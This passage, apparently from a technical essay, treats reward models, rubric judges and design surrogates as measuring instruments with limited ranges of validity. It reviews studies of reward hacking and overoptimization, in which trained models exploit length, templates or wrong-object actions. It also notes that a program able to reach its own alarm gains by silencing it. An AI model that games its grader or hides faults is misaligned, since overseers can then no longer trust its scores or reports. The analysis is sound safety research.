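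The argument about timing is stronger. In the furnace with the rare fault, the average true temperature stays within a degree of 800 °C for every threshold up to 804 °C, but at a threshold of 806 °C the program will almost certainly choose a faulty setting.

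## Learned graders and tests used as AI objectives

AI developers often train a system using a *learned grader*, a trained model whose score serves as the system's objective. They use one when they cannot write a program that judges the output, for example when a language model gives medical advice. Unlike a thermocouple, a learned grader has no data sheet that gives its measuring interval. Engineers use a similar model, called a *surrogate*, when an exact calculation exists but takes hours. They train the surrogate to imitate the calculation quickly and let an optimizer search with it instead. Surrogates are good test cases because an engineer can run the slow calculation on the winning design and measure the surrogate's error.

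### A reward model as an instrument

A reward model is a learned grader that scores text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually make one. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices under the formula

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r₁* − *r₂*))).

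If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by 1 point, 73 percent of people should prefer it, and if it leads by 2 points, 88 percent should.

The score is the reading, the comparisons are the calibration data, and the quantity to be measured is how strongly people prefer one answer to another. As Liu and colleagues point out, the comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to one question would not change any predicted choice. So an answer that scores 7 on one question may not be better than an answer that scores 5 on another.

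One of their examples shows how hard it is to say what such a model has learned. When asked who the South African president was, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer and more cautious. A reward model could fit this pair by learning to reward correctness, length or caution.

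Features like these can act as influence quantities. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, markdown formatting, certain phrases and emojis among the patterns that language models exploit to raise their scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add an authoritative tone to the list. Length is an influence quantity only if it raises the score without making the answer better. A longer account of a drug's side effects may be a better answer, just as a rod's temperature can be part of how a machinist defines its length.

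The range of validity would be the set of questions, kinds of answer and levels of quality for which the model's predicted preferences match people's within a stated margin. A data sheet might specify English medical questions, answers of 50 to 400 words in plain paragraphs, and a margin of 5 percentage points. To check this, a developer could take pairs of answers for which the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time, and see whether they choose it between 68 and 78 percent of the time. The developer should check long and short answers separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

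The comparison with a physical instrument is weak in several places. Nobody normally publishes such a data sheet for a reward model, and one would be hard to write. An engineer knows from physics that a thermocouple responds to the temperature of its terminals, and can look for similar effects. A reward model typically computes its score from thousands of internal numbers (4,096 in one model with 7 billion parameters), and there is no theory from which to list what those numbers respond to.

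People also disagree about the quantity being measured. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one 90 percent of the time, and the other half prefer the gentle one 90 percent of the time. The pooled data show an even split, so the two answers get the same score. The equal scores are accurate for the group as a whole but wrong for almost everyone in it. More comparisons would reduce the random error but would not settle whose preference the score should measure.

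### A hole in the range or a departure from it

When training raises a grader's score but not the quality of the output, it may have pushed outputs outside the range the developer checked, or it may have exploited a flaw within that range. As an example of the second case, suppose a grader overrates bulleted answers by 2 points and scores everything else correctly. If 5 percent of ordinary answers have bullets, the average error is 0.1 points and the grader passes its tests. If training then raises the share of bulleted answers to 80 percent, the average error rises to 1.6 points, although the error on any given answer has not changed.

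Training could also lead to answers outside the range where the grader was checked, such as answers with forty levels of nested bullets. The calibration data could not have shown how the grader would score them.

A developer can use existing data to look for a hole, by sorting ordinary outputs into types and measuring the error for each. Existing data are not enough to detect a departure, so the developer has to collect trusted judgements of the optimized outputs and compare those outputs with the calibration data.

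### Overoptimization of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human annotators. The gold model chose one answer from each pair, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on these choices. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

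For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates as

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). The gold score returns to its starting value at *d* = e^(*α*/*β*), which is e times as far, so the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. If *α* is three times *β*, the peak comes at a divergence of about 55 and the whole gain is gone at about 403.

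Larger language models gained less from the optimization than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

The gold score was itself the output of a model. This is an advantage within the experiment because the proxies learned from the gold model's choices, so the quantity they were meant to measure is known exactly. But the results can't show how far either score was from what people would have preferred. If the gold and proxy models overrated the same strange answers, the true decline would have been worse than the measured one.

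Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also accounts for how much comparison data the proxy learned from, and had an R² between 97 and 99 percent. The 2024 paper on direct alignment studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The older formula fitted well there too. Smaller models relied more on length, a known influence quantity, but adding a correction for it did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

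A researcher can't tell from the rise and fall of a gold score alone whether the proxy was flawed within the range where it had been checked or the language model had moved outside that range, because either would produce a peak. To distinguish the two, the researcher would need to find ordinary answers that resemble the optimized ones in length and style, and see whether the proxy already overrated them.

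### Rubrics for medical advice

Newer training methods often replace the single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question. A language model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The inexpensive judge used in training gave each answer a proxy score, and a stronger model from another company, which cost 20 times as much, gave it a gold score.

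At first both scores rose. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. By step 600 the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. A similar run on science questions ended worse. Its gold score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46.

Almost all of the training judge's errors were false positives. It often marked criteria as met when the stronger judge marked them as unmet, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1 percent of the criteria. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Such answers can satisfy criteria that recur across many questions, like "well-organized", while containing little information.

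Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge could shift its curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. That is correct, but a gold judge that became harsher as answers became more repetitive could produce the same fall. They acknowledge this possibility, and the change in the answers themselves makes it less likely. The physicians wrote the criteria but did not grade the answers.

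The run contains evidence for both explanations. The 29-point gap shows that the judges disagreed well before the gold score fell, so the training judge may have overrated generic criteria from the start. On the science questions, however, every late answer reached the maximum length, which suggests that the model had moved into conditions that were rare at first. Separating the two effects would require measuring how much the training judge overrated early answers that already used templates. If it overrated them as much as the late ones, training had only made an existing type of answer more common.

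The study's remedy, rubric dropout, omits a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. With about half of the criteria removed, the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1 percent on the medical test, compared with 28.2 percent under ordinary training, and 57.4 percent on the science test, compared with 50.4 percent. Scores still fell after their peaks, but by less. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a group of answers, averaged 27.0 percent on the medical test, below ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single run.

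### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A robot experiment offers a better check because a simulator records which objects moved. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer, a learned grader, received eight images of each attempt and estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded. The researchers trained the robot's control program to raise this probability. In comparison runs, they instead used the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

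They then ran the trained programs on a physical robot. The table gives the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer and the share that opened the upper drawer instead.

| Training objective | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical robot: success | Physical robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
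| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would conclude that training with Robometer had worked. Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and these were easy to recognize. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored successes above those attempts only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

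The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(*R*/*β*), as in the theorems on heavy tails. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored the average for its type and *β* were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 23 percent. The actual results were close to this. A type of attempt becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores below the successes.

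Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a test that a developer can run before training. It correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their full training studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one arrangement of a task that involved stacking coloured cubes, the test predicted an increase, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase, and such attempts disappeared.

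This is the clearest case of a hole. Before training, the robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent of its attempts, and Robometer scored those attempts highly. Its score depended on whether a drawer opened but hardly on which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Although these wrong-object attempts were common for this robot, they may have been rare in Robometer's training data. If so, they could have been outside its calibrated range even before optimization began. Testing Robometer on wrong-object attempts from its own training data would help settle this. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more such examples, which would make sense under either explanation.

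The altered images in the last row of the table control an influence quantity, the positions of objects that the instruction did not name. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, returned those objects to their starting places, and rendered the images again. Opening the upper drawer then no longer affected the score. Giving a zero whenever another object moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

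### Circuit designs that fail an exact check

Designers of radio circuits need to know how a piece of metal on a chip or board transmits and reflects signals. An electromagnetic solver can calculate this from the laws of physics, but slowly, so designers train surrogate models to predict the result. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe a failure they call the "optimization illusion", in which a surrogate is accurate on test designs and predicts that a design found by an optimizer is nearly perfect, but the design misses its target when simulated with the solver. They attribute this to searches that leave the region covered by the training data.

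A design can also fail because of the surrogate's ordinary errors inside its range of validity. In *MOTIF-RF*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) used surrogates of different accuracy to design a pair of coupled coils that pass signals around 45 gigahertz between two parts of a circuit. The surrogates predicted fractions of a signal, which have a size of at most 1. When the average error was about 0.04, the solver's result differed clearly from the prediction and the design failed. When the error was about 0.01, the design met its target. This suggests that ordinary errors inside the range caused the failure, because reducing the error on typical designs was enough to fix it. But a surrogate that is more accurate on typical designs may also be more accurate on unusual ones, so the failed search may still have left the range.

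*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (Liang, Frei and colleagues, 2026) compares a solver with a surrogate model, trained on about 1.26 million simulated circuit boards, as the judge of small changes to boards. According to the solver, the unchanged boards missed their targets by 0.3222 on average. Keeping the random changes that the surrogate scored best raised the error slightly, to 0.3263. When the solver chose among random changes instead, the error fell to 0.2819.

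The surrogate still contained useful information. The error was 0.2873 when the researchers used it both to propose the direction of a change and to choose the winner, and 0.2608 when it proposed directions and the solver chose the winner. The surrogate's scores agreed poorly with the solver's on unfamiliar targets and on boards already close to their targets. The poor agreement on unfamiliar targets looks like a departure from the surrogate's range of validity. Poor agreement on boards close to their targets can happen even within that range, because the differences between good boards may be smaller than the surrogate's ordinary error.

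Measuring distance from the training data can help separate these explanations. *Component-Level Inverse Design of Transmon Qubits Using Neural Networks* (2026), on parts for quantum computers, reports how a surrogate's error grows with distance from the nearest training design. The researchers used a solver to check 100 designs, ten from each of ten distance bands. All lay within the overall span of the training data, which covered some places much better than others. The same method would work for an optimizer's result. If random designs at the same distance have errors just as large, distance explains the failure, but if they are much more accurate, the optimizer has found a particular flaw.

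In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) trained surrogate models on 60 simulated designs for a power electronics module made of copper and ceramic layers. The optimizers went to the limits of the permitted layer thicknesses. New simulations there showed that one surrogate had underestimated the mechanical stress in the ceramic by up to 26 percent, while another had predicted the module's warping with an average error of 0.5 percent. Both were checked on the same designs, so the range of validity depended on which quantity the surrogate predicted.

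The stress error fell to between 1 and 10 percent after two rounds of adding simulations near the selected designs to the training data. This suggests that the original data was sparse near the limits of the permitted region, although the designs were inside it. None of the designs that Yeh checked had a lower ceramic stress than the best in the original database. Yeh also warns that the simulated stress depends on how finely the simulation divides up the material, so it is an imperfect reference.

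An optimizer does not have to end up where its surrogate's errors are largest. In *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026), the surrogate's error in resonant frequency averaged 0.72 gigahertz on test designs but was less than 0.2 gigahertz for three of four optimized antennas. The paper's explanation is that the method started many searches and tended to select designs where the surrogate was reliable. Four antennas are too few to show how often this works.

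### Proteins that would not dissolve

Protein designers can check a learned score in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and estimates how accurate its prediction is. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used this estimate as part of an objective. They started with random sequences and changed them over hundreds of steps, looking for proteins that AlphaFold2 confidently predicted would join into symmetrical rings.

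The team chose 150 designs with high confidence and made them in bacteria. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. The team then kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences with new ones from ProteinMPNN, a model that proposes sequences for a given shape. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 dissolved well, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre. At least 21 joined together in groups of the intended number. The team determined seven crystal structures, which differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond.

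The search had therefore found good shapes but bad sequences. AlphaFold2's confidence estimates the accuracy of a predicted shape, not whether a protein will dissolve, so it could have been accurate for the first 150 and still a poor guide to success, as at Three Mile Island. Wicky and colleagues suspected that the confidence was wrong, because a second structure predictor did not confidently predict the shape of most of the original sequences but did so for almost all of the new ones. However, the second predictor is also a learned model, and laboratory experiments could not show which predictor was right because proteins that do not dissolve are very hard to crystallize.

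The redesigned proteins were also very different from natural ones, so novelty alone does not explain the failure. Their confidence scores were also high, slightly above the minimum for the first batch. But the original search ran AlphaFold2 hundreds of times for each protein, while the redesign ran it only a few dozen times, to check sequences that another model had proposed. A high score was thus good evidence only after the lighter search. To tell whether the original search had found isolated errors in AlphaFold2 or had moved too far from its training data, researchers would need to measure each sequence's distance from that data and compare sequences from the two batches at equal distances.

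Later design work has kept the second step, redesigning the sequence. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022) describes rescuing other failed designs this way. *AlphaDesign* (2025), which also searches with AlphaFold, reports that redesigning the sequence was still crucial. AlphaFold works well as a filter on proteins designed by another method. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that one group raised the success rate for proteins that bind to a target by a factor of 8 to 30 by using AlphaFold to reject doubtful designs.

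### Tests that run out of scale

A grader or test can also saturate, which happens when a system gets too good for it, or at least scores as if it had. If a test's hardest questions are easy for two systems, both get nearly everything right, and the scores do not show which is better.

A simple model from *item-response theory*, the statistics of examinations, shows how quickly the information disappears. Let *θ* be a system's ability and *b* the difficulty of a question, on a common scale. The chance of a correct answer is

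*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

This formula is the same as the reward model's, with a question in place of the second answer. Each question contributes *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about *θ*, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table assumes 100 questions, all as hard as the hardest one on the test. A real test would measure ability less precisely, because its easier questions provide almost no information about how strong such a system is.

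| Ability above the hardest questions | Expected wrong answers out of 100 | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | practically 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12 | practically 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 16% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 78% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 97% | 5.5 |

Systems at levels 6 and 8 will usually both get 100 out of 100. The same test easily distinguishes systems at levels 0 and 2, which are just as far apart, because they get 50 and 12 answers wrong, respectively.

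Errors in the answer key can also cause a worse system to score higher near the top of the scale. If 2 of the key's 100 answers are wrong, a system that knows every true answer scores 98, while one that has memorized the key scores 100. Similarly, in a strong radiation field, a Geiger counter's reading can fall as the radiation increases.

A current example comes from the rubric experiments of 2026, in which Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the medical rubrics without dropout. The table shows the models' average scores between steps 400 and 600.

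| Model size (parameters) | Training judge, training rubrics | Gold judge, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 97.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 billion | 96.9% | 23.2% |
| 8 billion | 98.0% | 28.2% |

On the training rubrics, the three models score within about a point of each other, with the smallest slightly ahead of the middle one. On the harder test with the stricter judge, they are 12 points apart and rank in order of size. The two columns differ in both questions and judges, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. The models reached the top of the first scale by training on it, but their gold scores show that they were far from mastering medicine. A score near 100 percent can therefore mean either that a system is too capable for the test to measure or that it has learned to satisfy the grader.

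Training can continue after the scores bunch together. The method that Yang and colleagues used samples 16 answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of the answers score 0.97 and half score 0.98, this turns the scores into −1 and +1, just as it would if they were 0.2 and 0.8. A difference of 0.01, which may only be an error by the judge, then influences the model as much as a difference of 0.6. Huang and colleagues also found that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a whole group of answers late in training.

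## Writing the range of validity into the task

A developer could have the training program skip a question when a judge's scores for a group of answers differ by less than the judge's error. It seems that a task using any instrument could similarly require the instrument to stay within its rated operating conditions, as JCGM defines them, and reject readings taken outside those conditions.

In the revised furnace task, a reading counts only if

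- it lies between 0 and 1,100 °C,
- the meter's terminals are between 20 and 30 °C,
- the reading has changed by less than 5 °C in the past minute, and
- a technician has calibrated the thermocouple within the past year.

Let *C* be the set of states that meet this clause. If *C* lies entirely inside the valid region *D*, the program can no longer gain by freezing the terminals, and the steel is again within 20 °C of the highest temperature possible in *C*. A limit on salt would protect the farm's field in the same way, so a clause like this is worth having if somebody can write it correctly.

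### Conditions that nobody listed

The furnace clause doesn't prevent the program from aiming a burner at the thermocouple, because the false reading is steady, within the interval and taken with warm terminals. The owner can add a condition about flames, but only after thinking of this possibility.

Regulators have long drawn up such lists. OIML's *General requirements for measuring instruments* (2013) covers influences including heat, damp, dust, salt mist, vibration, unsteady mains power and radio waves from phones. But it requires a test only where the influence is likely to affect the instrument in operation, and it bases the limits for disturbances (influences outside the rated conditions) on how probable they are in the instrument's surroundings. An optimizer changes those probabilities. For example, terminals that might freeze once a winter could freeze more often when a program controls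 the fans.

As a rule, each test also varies only one influence quantity and keeps the others at their reference values. Suppose that *x* and *y* describe how far the terminals and the supply voltage have moved from their reference values, with 1 as the rated limit, and that the error in degrees is

2*x* + 2*y* + 20*xy*.

Testing each quantity separately finds an error of at most 2 °C, but the error is 24 °C when both are at their limits. With ten influence quantities, 20 tests cover every upper and lower limit one at a time, but it would take 1,024 tests to cover every combination in which all ten are at a limit. If several of the quantities raise the reading, a program may well choose one of those combinations.

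The best reply is that the owner only needs to list what the program can affect, not everything that could disturb the meter. If the program controls a fuel valve, some burners and a few fans, the owner can run through combinations of their settings and compare the meter with a second thermometer on the steel. The owner would probably find the flame on the thermocouple this way. The reply is much weaker for a system that can write software or give people instructions, because nobody can test everything it might do.

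### Instruments that check the conditions

To enforce the clause, the owner needs a second sensor at the terminals. That sensor also has a range of validity, and the program now benefits if it reads incorrectly. A stream of warm air could keep the small sensor at 25 °C while the fans chill the terminals beside it. A third instrument could check the second, but it would have its own range of validity.

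The conditions often become easier to check at each step of this regress. The thermocouple has to work at 1,100 °C, while the sensor at the terminals only has to work near room temperature. If it runs on a battery, OIML requires it to detect when the voltage falls below the maker's minimum and to respond. The owner can also replace a check with a physical arrangement, such as an insulated box around the terminals with a thermostat that the program cannot access. Somebody still has to assume that the thermostat works, but that is a modest assumption.

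The regress of checks is harder to stop for learned graders. If a reward model is valid for answers of 50 to 400 words, a few lines of code can check the length exactly. If it is valid only for medical questions, another learned model has to decide which questions are medical, and that model may be as unreliable on unusual inputs as the first.

### Margins at the limits

If colder terminals improve a program's result, it will keep them at exactly 20 °C, the lowest temperature allowed, because the best option often lies at a limit. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014), a paper on process control, notes that noise or a modelling error can then push the plant past the limit. Its method looks for an operating point near the limits that keeps the plant within them under the expected uncertainty, while sacrificing as little profit as possible.

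Suppose the sensor at the terminals has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. When the terminals are at exactly 20 °C, half of its readings are above 20. If the clause requires a reading of at least 22, terminals at 20 °C pass only 2.3 percent of the time. In its dictionary of chemical terms, IUPAC calls this gap between the real limit and the stricter one a *guard band* and notes that its width scales with the uncertainty. A sensor twice as precise would need a gap of only 1 °C for the same risk. Control engineers use the same reasoning to run plants closer to their limits, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers quotes their slogan as "Narrow the variance, shift the target".

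How much the margin sacrifices depends on what it restricts. Keeping the terminals at 22 °C instead of 20 °C takes a little more heating, but keeping the steel 20 degrees below its limit works against the purpose of the task, which was to give the owner hot steel.

A margin that suits a single measurement may also be too narrow for a search. If the program tries 1,000 settings that all leave the terminals at 19 °C, each has a 0.13 percent chance of producing a sensor reading above 22 °C, but the chance that at least one passes is about 74 percent. Measuring the chosen setting again would usually reveal the false reading, as long as the sensor's errors are random.

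### Limits that depend on the purpose

The conformity guide from ISO/IEC (2012) describes how to balance the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. That balance depends on the consequences of each mistake, so physics doesn't determine how wide a margin should be. OIML likewise allows requirements to differ between uses such as trade, health and law enforcement.

The range of validity itself also depends on how much error the owner can tolerate. The simple furnace meter adds a fixed 25 °C for its terminals, so its error from this source is 25 minus their actual temperature. An owner who can tolerate an error of 20 degrees can let the terminals vary from 5 to 45 °C, while an owner of the same meter who can tolerate only 5 degrees has to keep them between 20 and 30 °C. This is a problem for a designer who chose a physical procedure to keep human purposes out of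 the task, because the tolerable error depends on what the owner uses the meter for.

The damage is limited, though, because only a single number here depends on the purpose. Once the owner has settled on 5 degrees, whether terminals at 18 °C are acceptable depends on wires and voltages, and a program can apply the answer without any concept of forging. Somebody has already used human judgement to choose the number and decide which quantity the meter is supposed to measure. But the clause cannot supply the rest of the purpose. In the locked office, the thermometer would be well within its rated conditions, and every reading would satisfy the clause.

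### The flagged ozone readings

Limits can also exclude the result that people most need. From late 1978, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured the ozone layer using the ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scatters back into space. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units (DU), and 100 DU would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a first-hand account of how NASA processed the data. The ultraviolet signal alone does not determine the amount of ozone, so the software also relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 DU, and the software could not reliably process data far outside that range. It flagged any value below 180 DU as possibly wrong.

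According to a popular story, the software deleted the low values over Antarctica, and NASA found the ozone hole in its records only after British scientists announced it in May 1985. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story and published McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters wrote that data were "never just thrown out", and blamed the myth on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

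In June or July 1984 (McPeters's two accounts differ), the NASA team processed the data from October 1983 and saw a jump in the number of flags. They first suspected the ageing satellite but soon ruled that out. They then compared the satellite's readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths. The British station at Halley Bay had correct low readings but did not send them to the archive that NASA used. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data, which agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference.

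NASA's version comes from people with a reputation to defend, but the conference summary supports it. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, links to a copy and blames poor communication between research groups more than the software. Joseph Farman, who led the British work, complained in an interview, which a reader quotes under Schmidt's article, that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data. An earlier episode gives his complaint some support. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls making a plot in 1978 of where the processing of an older satellite's data had failed. The failures were mostly over Antarctica, and one cause of failure was ozone below a limit of about 200 DU. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter.

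A program told to find the thinnest ozone on Earth while ignoring flagged values would have picked a place just above 180 DU and missed the middle of the hole. Because NASA had kept the flagged data, the team could reprocess them. They extrapolated the calibration, making rough profiles for lower amounts by extending the profiles for 200 and 250 DU in a straight line. Later maps with better profiles showed that the errors had not been large. A task owner can follow the same policy by leaving doubtful readings out of the score, storing them, and having a person investigate when they suddenly become common.

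### What a rejected reading should score

A rejected reading still has to reach the program in some form. Many industrial sensors send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If 4 mA represents 0 °C and 20 mA represents 1,100 °C, each additional milliampere represents 68.75 °C, and currents outside the 4–20 mA range can signal a fault.

Manufacturers used to choose different fault currents, so NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, standardized them in a recommendation called NE 43. Inst Tools' *Transmitters 4-20mA Current Failure Alarm Limits* lists the levels. A current from 3.8 to 20.5 mA is a valid measurement, though within that range a current below 4 or above 20 mA indicates saturation. A current below 3.6 or above 21 mA means that the transmitter has failed. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) explains that early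 warning of a fault lets the control system limit the fault's effects. But a transmitter can signal only the faults it detects, and a meter that assumes its terminals are at 25 °C cannot detect that they are frozen.

The receiving program also has to treat the fault current as a warning rather than a measurement. After certain hardware failures, a Yokogawa pressure transmitter sends 21.6 mA, or 3.2 mA if the user has changed the setting. If the furnace sensor did the same and the program converted the current into degrees, a fault would read as 1,210 °C or −55 °C. At the 21.6 mA setting, a broken sensor would give a higher reading than any genuine temperature. A human operator would recognize the absurd number, and OIML allows regulators to exempt faults so serious that everyone interested in the result would notice, but that exemption is unsafe when the interested party is a program that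 maximizes the reading.

Engineers can handle a faulty value in several ways. *SITRANS P DS III/P410 with PROFIBUS PA* (Siemens, 2016) describes a pressure transmitter that can output a preset replacement, the last valid value or the wrongly calculated value. The consequences of each choice depend on the objective being optimized.

| A fault counts as | Program that raises the reading | Program that lowers the reading | Controller that holds 800 °C |
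|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | Avoids faults | Gains by breaking the sensor | Turns the burners up to full power |
| The last valid value | Heats the furnace once, breaks the sensor and keeps the score | Cools the furnace once and does the same | Stops correcting, or corrects endlessly in one direction |
| Failure of the whole task | Avoids faults, but has nothing to lose after one | The same | The same, if it plans ahead |

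Failing the whole task is the safest of these options when a program can break its own sensor, but it also rewards hiding a fault, because a program with access to the alarm does better by silencing it than by reporting the fault.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), a reinforcement learning paper, separates the reward that an action earns from the reward that the learning system sees. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody gives it negative feedback, but the spill is still bad. In the paper's experiments, a simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 1 point, and some squares on the way carried a 10-point penalty. In the simpler versions, the agent could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its reward. When missing rewards counted as zero, it learned to cross the penalty squares unobserved and to give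 up points for observation only when the reward was positive. When it learned nothing from steps without a visible reward, it gave up the 0.2 points at every step. Another agent estimated missing rewards from those it had seen before, and found the best route in all three versions of the grid.

That last method works because the agent could eventually see every reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst possible value for rewards that stay invisible. In its illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what the third path leads to, so it takes the gold. This policy does as well as possible in the worst case, but it may miss the treasure. The method also has a separate routine that seeks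 out rewards that are hard, but not impossible, to observe, so that pessimism doesn't discourage exploration too early.

For the furnace, assuming the worst means counting every rejected reading as 0 °C. The agent then gains nothing by chilling the terminals, but heating the steel to 1,150 °C also scores zero, even if the forge needs that temperature. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies agents that estimate rewards in unmonitored states from monitored ones. This could recover some of the lost options, but it is another extrapolated calibration.

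The guarantees in the 2024 and 2025 papers also assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or none at all. A thermocouple with frozen terminals is not truthful in this sense, because it gives a false reading. The rated-conditions clause would make it truthful by treating every false reading as missing, but only if the list of conditions were complete.

### A second instrument

A second instrument can expose a false reading even when nobody has listed the condition that caused it, provided that condition does not affect the second instrument in the same way. Two thermocouples with their terminals in the same cold room both show 825 °C. An optical pyrometer, which infers temperature from the glow of the steel and does not depend on those terminals, still shows about 800 °C.

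How the task combines the two readings matters as well. If the program maximizes their average, an error of 50 degrees in one instrument still adds 25 to the score. Suppose it maximizes the lower reading instead. With errors *E₁* and *E₂*, the score is

min(*R₁*, *R₂*) = *Q* + min(*E₁*, *E₂*),

which is too high only if both instruments read too high. The program would have to chill the terminals and also, say, reflect a bright flame off the steel into the pyrometer. This rule has a cost, because independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 °C make the lower reading 2.8 °C too low on average. A program that minimizes the temperature needs the higher of the two readings.

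A second instrument can be unreliable even if it is wired separately. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall. According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower's level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The operators pumped in liquid for over three hours without removing any. IChemE reports that the transmitter showed 2.64 metres and falling when the liquid had reached 30 metres. An independent switch should have sounded an alarm at 7.9 feet (2.4 metres), but it never did. The tower overflowed, and the explosion killed 15 people.

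Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out, a check that works on a different principle, would have shown that liquid was accumulating, however high the level was. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the control display did not show this imbalance clearly enough to alert the operators. Flow meter errors add up over hours, but with nothing leaving the tower, the imbalance was far too large for them to matter.

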